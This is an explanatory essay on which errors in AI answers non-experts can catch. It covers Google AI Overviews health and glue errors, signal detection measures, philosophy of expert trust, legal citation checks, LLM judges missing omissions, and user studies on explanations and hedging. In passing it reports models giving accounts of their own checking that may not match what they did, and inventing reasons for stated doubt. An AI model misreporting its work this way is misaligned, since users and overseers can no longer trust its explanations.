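# Which errors in AI outputs non-experts can and cannot detect

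## What counts as catching an error

People now routinely ask AI systems medical, legal, mathematical and technical questions in fields where they have no training, and some of the answers are wrong. Which of those errors they notice, and which they act on without a second thought, is partly a question for experimental psychology. Philosophers and economists asked the same question about doctors and car mechanics long before chatbots existed.

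In January 2026 the Guardian reported mistakes in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called that "completely incorrect" and warned that a patient who followed it might not stay well enough to have treatment, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. Google replied that many of the Guardian's examples were incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of its summaries are factual. Later that month Google removed some of its health summaries, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026).

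A dietitian who treats pancreatic cancer would immediately spot the mistake in advising a patient to avoid fatty food. Pancreatic Cancer UK explains that the tumour can cut the supply of digestive enzymes or stop them from reaching the food, so patients absorb too few nutrients and lose weight. They need calories, and fatty foods supply a lot of them. Replacement enzymes, taken with meals, treat the poor digestion. The wrong advice sounds careful to most other people because they have heard that fatty food is unhealthy, and resting a sick organ seems sensible. *Pancreatic cancer nutrition* (2026), from the hospice Dorothy House, lists whether to follow a low-fat diet as a common question and answers "NO".

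An error is a claim or recommendation in an AI's answer that contradicts the established knowledge of the field, even if nobody notices it or it does no harm. An invented court case is also an error. Errors differ greatly in what it takes to catch them. When specialists disagree, a lay user who doesn't object has not clearly missed an error.

A lay user is a person without training in the field that a given answer belongs to, so a surgeon is a lay user of tax advice. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone with an extensive fund of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions. That skill matters here because anyone who has read the hospice's leaflet can catch this error about fat, but is no better able to catch one about, say, drug interactions.

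### Four abilities

"Catching" an error can mean at least four things. Suspicion is doubting an answer enough to consider checking it. Verification is testing the answer against something other than the answer. Understanding is seeing why the answer is wrong once someone has pointed out the error, and correction is replacing the answer with a right one.

Suppose a man with pancreatic cancer is losing weight, and his daughter, an accountant, reads the summary. She finds it odd that someone who is getting thinner should eat leaner food, and her suspicion is well founded. She searches further and finds ActiveBeat's *Pancreatic Cancer Diet*, a web article that repeats the low-fat advice and attributes it to doctors. Her doubt disappears. She did check the answer against an outside source, but that source was wrong too. Running the original search again might only have confused her, since the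 Guardian found that the same query could produce different summaries at different times.

Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* tells patients that the disease rules out no foods and that those who have lost weight should avoid low-fat products. If she finds it, she will know that the summary was wrong but not why. A nurse on the charity's support line could explain the enzymes to her in a couple of minutes, and she would probably understand. Correcting the summary is harder, because if she simply reversed its advice and added fat to every meal, the meals would need more enzymes, and she does not know how many. She could also get the diet right by copying the charity's advice without understanding it, so the four abilities are not a sequence in which each depends on the one before.

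*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for people who supervise AI systems, makes a related distinction between monitoring, which includes noticing a problem, and intervention, which requires the means to stop or change something. In experiments on lay users, showing people an error and asking whether they can see it measures their understanding, but not whether they would have suspected anything unprompted, which is usually what matters in daily use.

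### Distrust and discrimination

Even for suspicion alone, a count of the errors caught can mislead, because a person who doubts everything catches every error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed that researchers study the detection of inaccurate AI outputs with signal detection theory, a body of work on how observers tell a signal from noise. It starts from two numbers. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that a person flags as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the same person flags as wrong. Discrimination, the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, depends on both, and its standard measure is d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

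d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The formula assumes that every answer gives the reader some feeling of wrongness. The strength of that feeling follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong answers, which has the same width but sits d' standard deviations higher. The reader flags any answer for which the feeling exceeds a threshold, k. The false alarm rate is the part of the right-answer curve above k, so its z-value is −k. The hit rate is the part of the wrong-answer curve above k, so its z-value is d' − k. Subtracting the first z-value from the second cancels k and leaves d', which measures how different wrong and right answers look to this reader, regardless of how readily the reader flags answers in general. A d' of zero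 means that the reader flags right and wrong answers at the same rate.

A sceptic who flags 90% of wrong answers and 85% of right ones has z-values of 1.28 and 1.04, which give a d' of about 0.25. A second reader who flags 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones has z-values of −0.25 and −1.64, which give a d' of about 1.39. If each reads 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, the sceptic flags 90 wrong answers and 765 right ones, while the second reader flags 40 wrong answers and 45 right ones.

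| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are justified | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 90 of 100 | 765 of 900 | 10.5% | 0.25 |
| Second reader | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 47% | 1.39 |

The chance that a given answer is wrong is 10% before anyone flags it and 10.5% after the sceptic flags it, so the sceptic's flags give almost no information about which answers are wrong, despite the high hit rate. The second reader misses 60 errors, which is far too many where a missed error could kill somebody, but this reader could catch more by lowering the threshold for flagging. At the sceptic's false alarm rate of 85%, the same d' would yield a hit rate of about 99%. Changing the threshold would not help the sceptic, who does not perceive the difference between right and wrong answers.

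General distrust of AI doesn't count as catching an error, and it can do harm, since a patient who rejects everything also rejects good advice. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a bias towards accepting the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who design tests of how well employees work with AI, make a similar point about warnings in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. They write that knowing that models invent things is useful, but that it differs from catching an invention in one's own work under time pressure.

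A checker can catch nearly every error and still raise many false alarms. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond Accuracy*, although their checkers were AI models, not people. They had five models audit restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements. The models could always see the review that exposed the fault. The researchers varied how detailed an account of its own checking came with each recommendation. The models caught over 99% of the faulty recommendations however detailed the account was, but in the most susceptible model, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew longer. Reporting only the hit rate would have made that model look nearly perfect. The researchers also recorded whether a model that rejected a faulty recommendation named the requirement it actually broke, which happened in 98% of cases.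 Studies of people often skip this step, and so count an error as caught even when the person flagged it for a bad reason.

Training does not automatically fix the threshold either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, found that the design of the AI tool shifted how much evidence people required, and that domain expertise did not protect them from this. Any single d' is also an average over the answers in the test, so the accountant might score very high on spreadsheet formulas and close to zero on diets.

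### The problem before AI

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) asked how people can rationally believe claims for which they have no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He answered that a layman can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe the claim. The layman's belief can then be rational even if he is unable to conduct the expert's inquiry, judge its quality or even follow it. Hardwig concluded that where expert opinion exists, a rational layman should usually not make up his own mind. The layman may raise objections, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether an objection is any good.

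Hardwig argues that a layman who asks the right questions will unmask a few quacks, "but only the more obvious ones". The layman may suspect that his doctor is incompetent, but to verify it, in the sense used above, he would generally have to know what doctors know. Asking other doctors only extends his reliance on experts.

Scientists also depend on one another. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory in the ways their results might require. Ben Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts are interdependent but rejects Hardwig's premise that the layman has no evidence for the claim itself. Either way, someone who relies on an expert still needs grounds for thinking that the expert did the work. With a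 chatbot those grounds are weak because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a model's account of the steps it took may not match what it did.

Economists have studied this problem from the customer's side. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence good for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. The term extends an older classification, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate with clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking it. The buyer of a repair or a diagnosis may never learn how good it was. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a garage that replaces brake shoes too early, where the new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. Buyers can also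 mistake good work for bad, since a tooth may ache even though the dentist did nothing wrong. Darby and Karni argued that competition does not eliminate fraud in such markets, because detecting it is costly for the buyer.

AI errors can occur without fraud, but the same feedback is missing. If the father in the example eats low-fat food and keeps losing weight, the family can't tell whether the diet is at fault, because the disease causes weight loss anyway.

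*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways a layperson can judge a claim without becoming an expert: assessing the issue directly or assessing the people who testify about it. The first looks hopeless almost by definition. Goldman took the second and asked how a novice could justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other. He listed five sources of evidence, some of which are still available to a chatbot user, but in weaker form.

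A novice can first look at an expert's arguments, but these consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot establish. If one side answers every objection and the other does not, the novice can still take that as some sign of superior knowledge. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. A chatbot will give as many reasons as a user asks for, which is more than most patients get from a doctor. But it normally has no opponent in the conversation, and it is just as fluent when it is wrong.

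The second source is agreement among other experts, which Goldman analyses using probability. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The expert's endorsement multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by four, so even odds become 80%. Endorsement by a second, independent expert of the same quality multiplies the odds by four again, raising the probability to 94%. If the second expert would echo the first equally often whether the claim is true or false, the probability stays at 80%. Goldman calls such an expert a non-discriminating reflector. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that Goldman's general principle about non-independent opinions is not always true and that his formal proof assumes too much. The arithmetic still holds for a pure echo, though, and two chatbots that learned from much the same text may come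 close to one. Calling the charity's nurse is therefore a better check than asking a second chatbot, even without considering her training.

The third source, credentials, has a rough equivalent in a model's published test scores. These are averages, so a user can't tell from them whether a particular answer is wrong. The fourth source is evidence of interests and biases. Goldman's example is research on cancer drugs, where 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of studies with pharmaceutical sponsors. Such evidence helps a chatbot user very little. The companies have commercial interests, but nobody stood to gain from the advice about fat, so a user looking for motives would have found none.

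Goldman thought that track records might be the best source of evidence about whom to trust. Laypeople can't assess an eclipse prediction when it is made, but on the day anyone can see whether it was right. Likewise, a car owner who could not have named the fault can see that the car runs again. Chatbot users can build up similar records, and in some areas they do so every day. The accountant sees whether a formula balances her books, and after a few hundred formulas she has real grounds for trusting the next one. Users can't build such a record for credence goods, because they never get to see whether the answers were right. The accountant's experience with formulas is only weak evidence about the chatbot's answers on enzymes.

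## Errors sorted by what it takes to catch them

The accountant can test a spreadsheet formula but not a diet. A quick search would expose some of the mistakes she misses, while others take years of training to see. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) includes a table of four kinds of mistake AI makes in legal work and what catches each. Hicks wrote it for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records and builds free tools for searching them.

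### Four mistakes in one brief

Suppose a tenant without a lawyer sues her landlord over a deposit and has a chatbot draft her brief.

One of the cases in the brief does not exist. Hicks's remedy is Citation Lookup, a free tool on the project's database, CourtListener, that finds a case from its citation. The tenant needs no legal knowledge to use it, but it checks only one citation at a time. If she pastes in a whole page, the tool looks up only the first citation it finds, and she could take one good result as proof that all the citations are real. Developers can use a version that checks every citation in a document against a database of more than 18 million citations. A citation that the tool can't find may still be genuine, because no database is complete.

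Another case is real but does not support the point the brief makes. Citation Lookup would find it. Here Hicks prescribes reading the case carefully, which the tenant can do up to a point. She will notice if the case is about a car crash, but she may not notice that the judge described a helpful rule only to reject it.

The brief also relies on a case that a higher court has since overturned. Reading the case more carefully would not reveal this, because the later ruling is in a different document. Lawyers use a citator, an index of what later courts have done with each decision. Commercial citators come with paid research subscriptions. The Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it on a benchmark that the project made with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. Until the free citator is ready, the tenant has to learn that citators exist and then find somebody with a subscription.

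Finally, the brief concedes that the tenant reported a broken boiler late, which the landlord never raised. Hicks reports that the legal AI company Harvey found that even the strongest models made needless concessions in their briefs and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The tenant can catch a false concession from memory, but a true one just looks honest. Hicks's remedy is a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

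### Seven resources

All four of these mistakes can look like ordinary legal writing. Readers can already catch other errors by using common sense, paying attention to what the answer says, or drawing on what they know about their own situation. These three resources and Hicks's four remedies make seven in total.

| What the checker needs | Example of an error | What a lay user can do |
|---|---|---|
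| Common sense | Glue in pizza sauce | Reject it on sight |
| Attention to contradictions | "All three papers" in an answer about four | Reread the answer and compare its claims |
| Knowledge of their own circumstances | Advice on a drug that ignores when the symptoms began | Supply the facts and ask which others matter |
| A lookup | A court case that does not exist | Search for it in a database |
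| A careful reading of the source | A real case that does not support the point | Read it, and get help with technical passages |
| A specialist index | A decision that a later court overturned, or withdrawn medical guidance | Find out which index the field uses and who has access |
| Trained judgement | A wrong inference, a missing warning, a needless concession | Ask a specialist |

In May 2024, when Google had just introduced AI Overviews across the United States, one summary suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to make the cheese stick (Fortune, 2024). According to Lifehacker, users traced the idea to an 11-year-old Reddit post. People can recognize this error from everyday knowledge of food.

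Another summary recommended eating rocks for their minerals. Google explained in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat, and that one of the few web pages on the subject was satire republished by a geological software provider. A cautious user who followed the link would have reached that provider's site, which looks like a respectable source on rocks. Common sense catches this error better than checking the source does, so a resource lower in the table does not necessarily replace those above it.

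Contradictions also take no training to spot. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists question an AI system about the scientists' own papers. One answer drew on four papers but described a theme of "all three". A contradiction proves that at least one statement is wrong but doesn't show which one. Many wrong answers also contain no contradictions. When asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the acronym as "Boundary Value Problem", although the papers meant blade vortex interaction, and gave a coherent explanation based on the wrong meaning.

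Users can also catch some errors because they know about themselves and what they asked. One of the scientists discovered a faulty citation only because it contained the scientist's own name. Another asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, which are components that steer light by diffraction, and got an account of their properties and uses instead. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said. "But it's not the question that was asked." A lay user could catch this by rereading the question after the answer.

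Readers can also catch some errors in technical material by reading carefully, even if they lack expertise in the subject. The system reported that a simulation and an experiment differed by up to 16%, but the source paper gave a range of 1–14%. Anyone who found the passage in the paper could compare the numbers without knowing what the simulation was for.

### How scientists sorted the same errors

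Martin-Boyle and colleagues sorted errors by what is wrong with the answer rather than by what it takes to catch them. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and criticised an AI system's answers. The team derived 20 error patterns from these criticisms and grouped them into seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations (invented content), incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and system failures. Ten more scientists then tested this schema. Each commented freely on answers about their own papers before going through a checklist based on the schema.

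Errors of the same type can take different knowledge to catch. The hallucination category includes a reference to page 13 of a ten-page article, which anyone holding the article can catch, and a false account of how diffractive optics work, which a scientist caught by knowing the physics. A developer may want to treat these inventions together, but they pose very different problems for a lay user. The researchers draw a related distinction when they discuss automation. They think software could partly check citations, page numbers and notation, whereas catching false technical content, missed main points and misread questions requires an understanding of the field.

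Without prompting, all ten scientists noticed that the system had misinterpreted a paper, which takes a thorough knowledge of the paper, but only one noticed false citation details, which a search would have exposed. With the checklist, eight noticed them, by the study's tally. The scientists could have checked the citations from the start, but most did not think to until asked. The seven resources therefore indicate who could catch an error, but not whether they will.

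The scientists were also unusual readers because they had written the papers, so they would have easily noticed a distortion of their own argument. Each saw different answers, which makes some of the other counts hard to interpret. One scientist noticed a redirected question unprompted and two did with the checklist, which could mean that such errors were rare or that people missed them. The system ran on Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model from 2023, so its error frequencies are weak evidence about current models. The lapse over citations was the readers' own, so a better model would not necessarily fix it.

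### Errors that are hard to place

An omission gives the reader no wrong statement to notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this affects AI models that check other models' work. The researchers built 500 pairs of clinical notes like those that AI scribes draft from conversations between doctors and patients. One note in each pair was clean, and the other had a single error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in the rest. AI judges of eight designs scored the notes after reading the transcript. They gave the flawed note the lower score 79–94% of the time when it contained an addition or alteration, but only 50–63% of the time when it was missing a fact, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

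Rewording the request did not make the judge detect omissions well enough to be useful. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, because it no longer had to notice what was missing without a list to check against. The more sensitive of two methods that work this way flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%, so it still missed most of them.

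*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same weakness in a different task. Three older open models reviewed lists of acceptable answers that the researchers had tampered with. The models caught 71–86% of the wrong entries, but the two smaller ones recovered only 10–15% of the deleted valid entries. The largest recovered 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every list that was already complete. A lay user who asks a second chatbot "is anything missing?" may get a long list of suggestions with no good way to tell which matter.

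Trained people seem to be better at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians who reviewed notes caught omissions about as often as factual errors. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a breast surgery team used an AI assistant to summarise 62 patient charts. 84% of the accuracy ratings were high, but 45% of the completeness ratings were negative. Physicians presumably know what a note should contain. A lay user doesn't, but can sometimes check against a published source. If the accountant compared Google's summary point by point with the charity's advice, she would see that the charity discusses replacement enzymes and could check whether the summary did. Catching an omission therefore takes trained judgement unless somebody has published what a complete answer contains, in which case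 a careful comparison is enough.

An answer can also be correct in general but wrong for the person who reads it. *Using large language model to guide patients* gives the example of patients who ask their doctor for an antiviral against COVID-19 but forget to say when their symptoms began, which the doctor needs to know to decide whether they are eligible. A chatbot that recommended the drug would be giving accepted medical advice, but that advice could be wrong for a patient who fell ill two weeks ago. The patient doesn't know that the date matters. A doctor would normally ask for it, but AI systems often don't ask for such details. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* assessed AI-drafted replies to messages from primary care patients and found shortcomings in information gathering in 52 of 139 replies to general messages. Users can partly make up for this by asking the chatbot which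 facts about them would change its answer, though its list may have gaps.

Some advice is absurd in ways that only a specialist can see. To a dietitian, Google's advice about fat is about as absurd as putting glue on pizza. Most other people can use common sense to reject the glue, but common sense supports the advice about fat. Futurism's *Dangerous Advice* contrasts such health errors with AI Overviews getting the year wrong, which at worst frustrates users.

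The same error thus belongs in different rows of the table for different readers. A lay user can't sense which row applies, because an answer that needs a specialist to check it can feel the same as one that needs no checking. Deciding what to check by how much harm a mistake would do is therefore safer than going by how odd the answer sounds.

### Why the best-known errors are the checkable ones

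Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students to describe hallucinations they had seen, how they spotted them and why they thought AI systems produce them. The students made 87 comments about particular problems. Nearly a quarter concerned incorrect or non-existent sources, the most common problem, followed by other invented information. Another 14% concerned incomplete, overly general or irrelevant answers.

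Made-up content features prominently in students' reports of AI errors. Shoufan and Esmaeil think this more likely reflects detection bias, the tendency of reports to contain the errors people can notice, than the actual mix of errors AI systems make. A student can check whether a reference exists, but flawed reasoning takes expertise to detect and often passes unnoticed. The students also reported errors most often in programming and other technical subjects, where they had training and could run the code. One described code for Arduino, a hobbyist circuit board, that looked correct but failed when tested.

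User reports can make a rarer error look more common than a frequent one, because the number of reports is the number of errors multiplied by the share that users notice and report. For example, if 1,000 answers contain 20 invented references and 100 misstated sources, and users report 80% of the invented references and 5% of the misstated sources, there will be 16 reports of invented references and 5 of misstated sources. Invented references will look about three times as common as misstated sources, although they are only a fifth as common.

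The survey can't establish that this happened, because nobody examined the answers the students had received. The request for examples of "hallucination" may also have shaped the replies, because many people associate the word with invention, and a student who had received an incomplete answer might not have thought it qualified. Still, the students' methods fit the explanation. Of 96 useful comments on how they spot hallucinations, only 46% described any form of verification, and nearly a third of those were about questioning the same model again. The other comments described impressions, such as an answer that seemed illogical or too long. Such impressions would rarely reveal that the AI had plausibly misstated a real source.

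Martin-Boyle and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When people who knew the source papers checked the answers, the most common failures were incorrect and incomplete answers, and hallucinations made up no more than 15% of the errors for any type of question. The system and tasks were different, so these results don't measure the bias among the students. Oddly, students mentioned bad references more than anything else, while nine of ten senior scientists overlooked them at first. The most likely reason is that the students wanted the references and looked them up, whereas the scientists were judging what the answers said about their work.

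Catalogues of known AI errors include only those that someone noticed and reported. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, draws on a press article about Google's health summaries. That coverage existed because the Guardian took the summaries to charities and medical experts. Thousands of patients could have read and followed the advice about fat without producing an entry. Databases of court rulings on AI-fabricated material are similarly skewed. A judge or an opponent can look up a fake case, but an opponent who benefits from a needless concession has no reason to complain. The counts in such catalogues are therefore minimums, and the share of each kind of error partly reflects how easy that kind is to notice.

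Companies also tend to fix the errors people report, so the ones that remain are harder to see. After the episode with the glue and the rocks, Google limited satire and humour in its summaries and restricted the use of forum posts where they could mislead. These changes were sensible, but a fall in complaints afterwards would not show that other kinds of error had become rarer. Google's post also reported a content policy violation on fewer than one in seven million queries. That figure counts summaries that were potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against policy, so it doesn't measure how many were wrong.

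To count errors that nobody reports, researchers must start with the right answers. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which doctors had written to specialists for advice. It compared AI systems' recommendations with physician panels' ratings of 4,249 possible actions. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026), which used an AI model to score responses, also found more harm from omissions than from wrong statements. Across six models, the lowest average score for harm by omission was 0.79, and the highest for harm by wrong statements was 0.61. Patients' complaints would reveal few of these omissions, because a patient who never hears of a necessary test doesn't know it was left out.

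## When users become suspicious, and whether checking helps them

Nothing had prompted most of the scientists to doubt the false citations in the AI system's answers. Several research teams have studied what makes people doubt an AI answer by changing how the answers looked or what people could check them against. They measured whether people became better at telling wrong answers from right ones, or whether their trust in all answers simply rose or fell.

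### What makes people doubt an answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts. In nine of those 13, the participant submitted the wrong answer, with an average confidence of 6.15 on a seven-point scale. People who agreed with a right answer were slightly less confident, at 5.97. Contradictions made some participants suspicious. One noticed that ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, kept asking about the individual facts and reached the right answer.

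The researchers then ran a larger experiment with 308 American adults, having registered their analysis plan in advance. Participants answered eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictitious AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses with GPT-4o, and half of them were wrong. A response could include an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

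If disagreeing with Theta counts as flagging its answer, the published averages give these hit rates, false alarm rates and values of d':

| What came with Theta's answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| An explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Links to sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| An explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

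A negative d' means that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, which is worse than chance. Most people's hunches on these questions were therefore wrong, and they doubted correct answers that conflicted with what they already believed. A patient with pancreatic cancer could reject correct advice to eat more fat for the same reason.

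Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Acceptance rose by 11 percentage points for right answers and almost 5 for wrong ones, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two effects. People given links rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones. The links therefore helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but only improved their performance from worse than chance to slightly better than chance.

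Some participants also became suspicious when sources or explanations were missing. In their comments, 29 wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources, and 28 when it gave no explanation. A missing source was not a sign of error in this experiment, because the researchers had left links out of right and wrong answers equally often, though it might be a useful warning in ordinary life.

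Contradictions were a better clue. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. In the Brazil question, Theta answered yes and then put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself, even though they could have refuted the contradictory ones by reading closely. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so some of the difference may come from the three questions themselves.

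### Length and a confident tone

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurements of how well people judge AI answers by reading them. Each of the 301 American participants saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. Some participants judged answers by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level. Others judged answers by GPT-4o mini, a small version of GPT-4o, to trivia questions.

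The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's confidence, which users normally don't see. For the exam questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose (A, B, C or D). For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

They then measured two gaps. The calibration gap concerns whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If people are on average 90% confident in a group of answers and only 60% of them are correct, their confidence is off by 30 points. The researchers sorted the estimates into bands by confidence, found this difference in each band and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more estimates:

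expected calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |average confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of estimates in band m and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated judge scores zero.

The discrimination gap concerns whether people give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The AUC (area under the curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d', the AUC equals the share of the standard bell curve below d'/√2, so either measure can be converted into the other.

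| | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

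With ordinary explanations, people judged answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.589, or a d' of about 0.32. GPT-3.5's own confidence reached a d' of about 0.96, so it contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, most of which the explanations left out. Participants who rated their knowledge of a subject above 50% were not measurably better than other participants at judging answers in that subject.

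The calibration gap is harder to interpret. The researchers picked questions so that the model's confidence was spread evenly from low to high, which made the models less accurate than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A participant with a realistic idea of how often the model gets trivia right would have seemed overconfident. The discrimination gap doesn't have this problem, because the AUC depends only on how a person ranks the answers, not on how high the estimates are overall.

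In a second round of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of different lengths and degrees of certainty. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was of it. People were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no difference.

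Hedged wording lowered people's confidence, and "I am not sure" lowered it more than "I am somewhat sure". But the model had written each hedge on request, regardless of its actual confidence, and it sometimes made up a reason for the doubt. For example, one question was about a moving cart that hits another and sticks to it. When asked to explain why it wasn't sure that both carts would have the same velocity, GPT-3.5 wrote that they might move in different directions, then wrote a few sentences later that they were stuck together.

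To estimate the effect of honest hedging, the researchers kept only the judgements for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5 they kept "not sure" when its confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above that. On these judgements, people's AUC was 0.694 (a d' of about 0.72), compared with 0.589 for ordinary explanations. This probably overstates the improvement somewhat, since the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649, still clearly higher than for ordinary explanations. However, nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently honest, so the results can't show whether people would learn to rely on them.

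Matching the model's wording to its confidence helped participants see which answers were doubtful, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace the doubtful ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions.

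Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why models explain doubtful answers so confidently. One is that developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that a model writes its explanation after committing to an answer, so it may produce whatever text best fits that answer. Newer models would get many more of the questions right than the older ones in the study, but higher accuracy alone wouldn't stop readers from mistaking long explanations for good ones.

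### The conversational format

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 participants, in which the same short texts appeared as an online encyclopedia entry, as a reply that a chatbot typed out on screen, or as speech from a voice assistant. The researchers wrote the texts from Wikipedia and other reliable sources and put two to four errors into the inaccurate versions, so the mistakes did not come from a model. One text gave the correct advice to make loud noises when you meet a wolf, but gave the wrong reason, that the noise would keep the wolf from noticing you.

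In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate texts when they heard them from a voice assistant than when they read them in an encyclopedia. The evidence is weaker for the chatbot, with which people did significantly worse than with the encyclopedia only in the second experiment. Showing the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia on the screen, rather than no brand, made no difference.

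Listening may have been worse because listeners, unlike readers, couldn't go back over the text. That can't explain a difference between two written formats. Anderl and colleagues suspect that a conversation triggers people's habits from talking to other people, such as assuming that a speaker is trying to be truthful. Participants felt more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being in both conversational formats. Those who felt this more strongly found the texts more credible, as did those who found the texts easier to understand. These links with credibility are correlations. The participants also only watched or listened to someone else's exchange, which may have weakened the effect.

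*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found a similar pattern. People rated false health texts as more credible when they looked like a chatbot conversation than when they looked like an article, but average ratings across true and false texts didn't differ significantly between the two formats. A survey that only asked which format people trusted more would have missed this. False texts also received relatively high credibility ratings when they looked like discussion-forum posts, which suggests that the conversational format matters more than whether the text appears to come from an AI.

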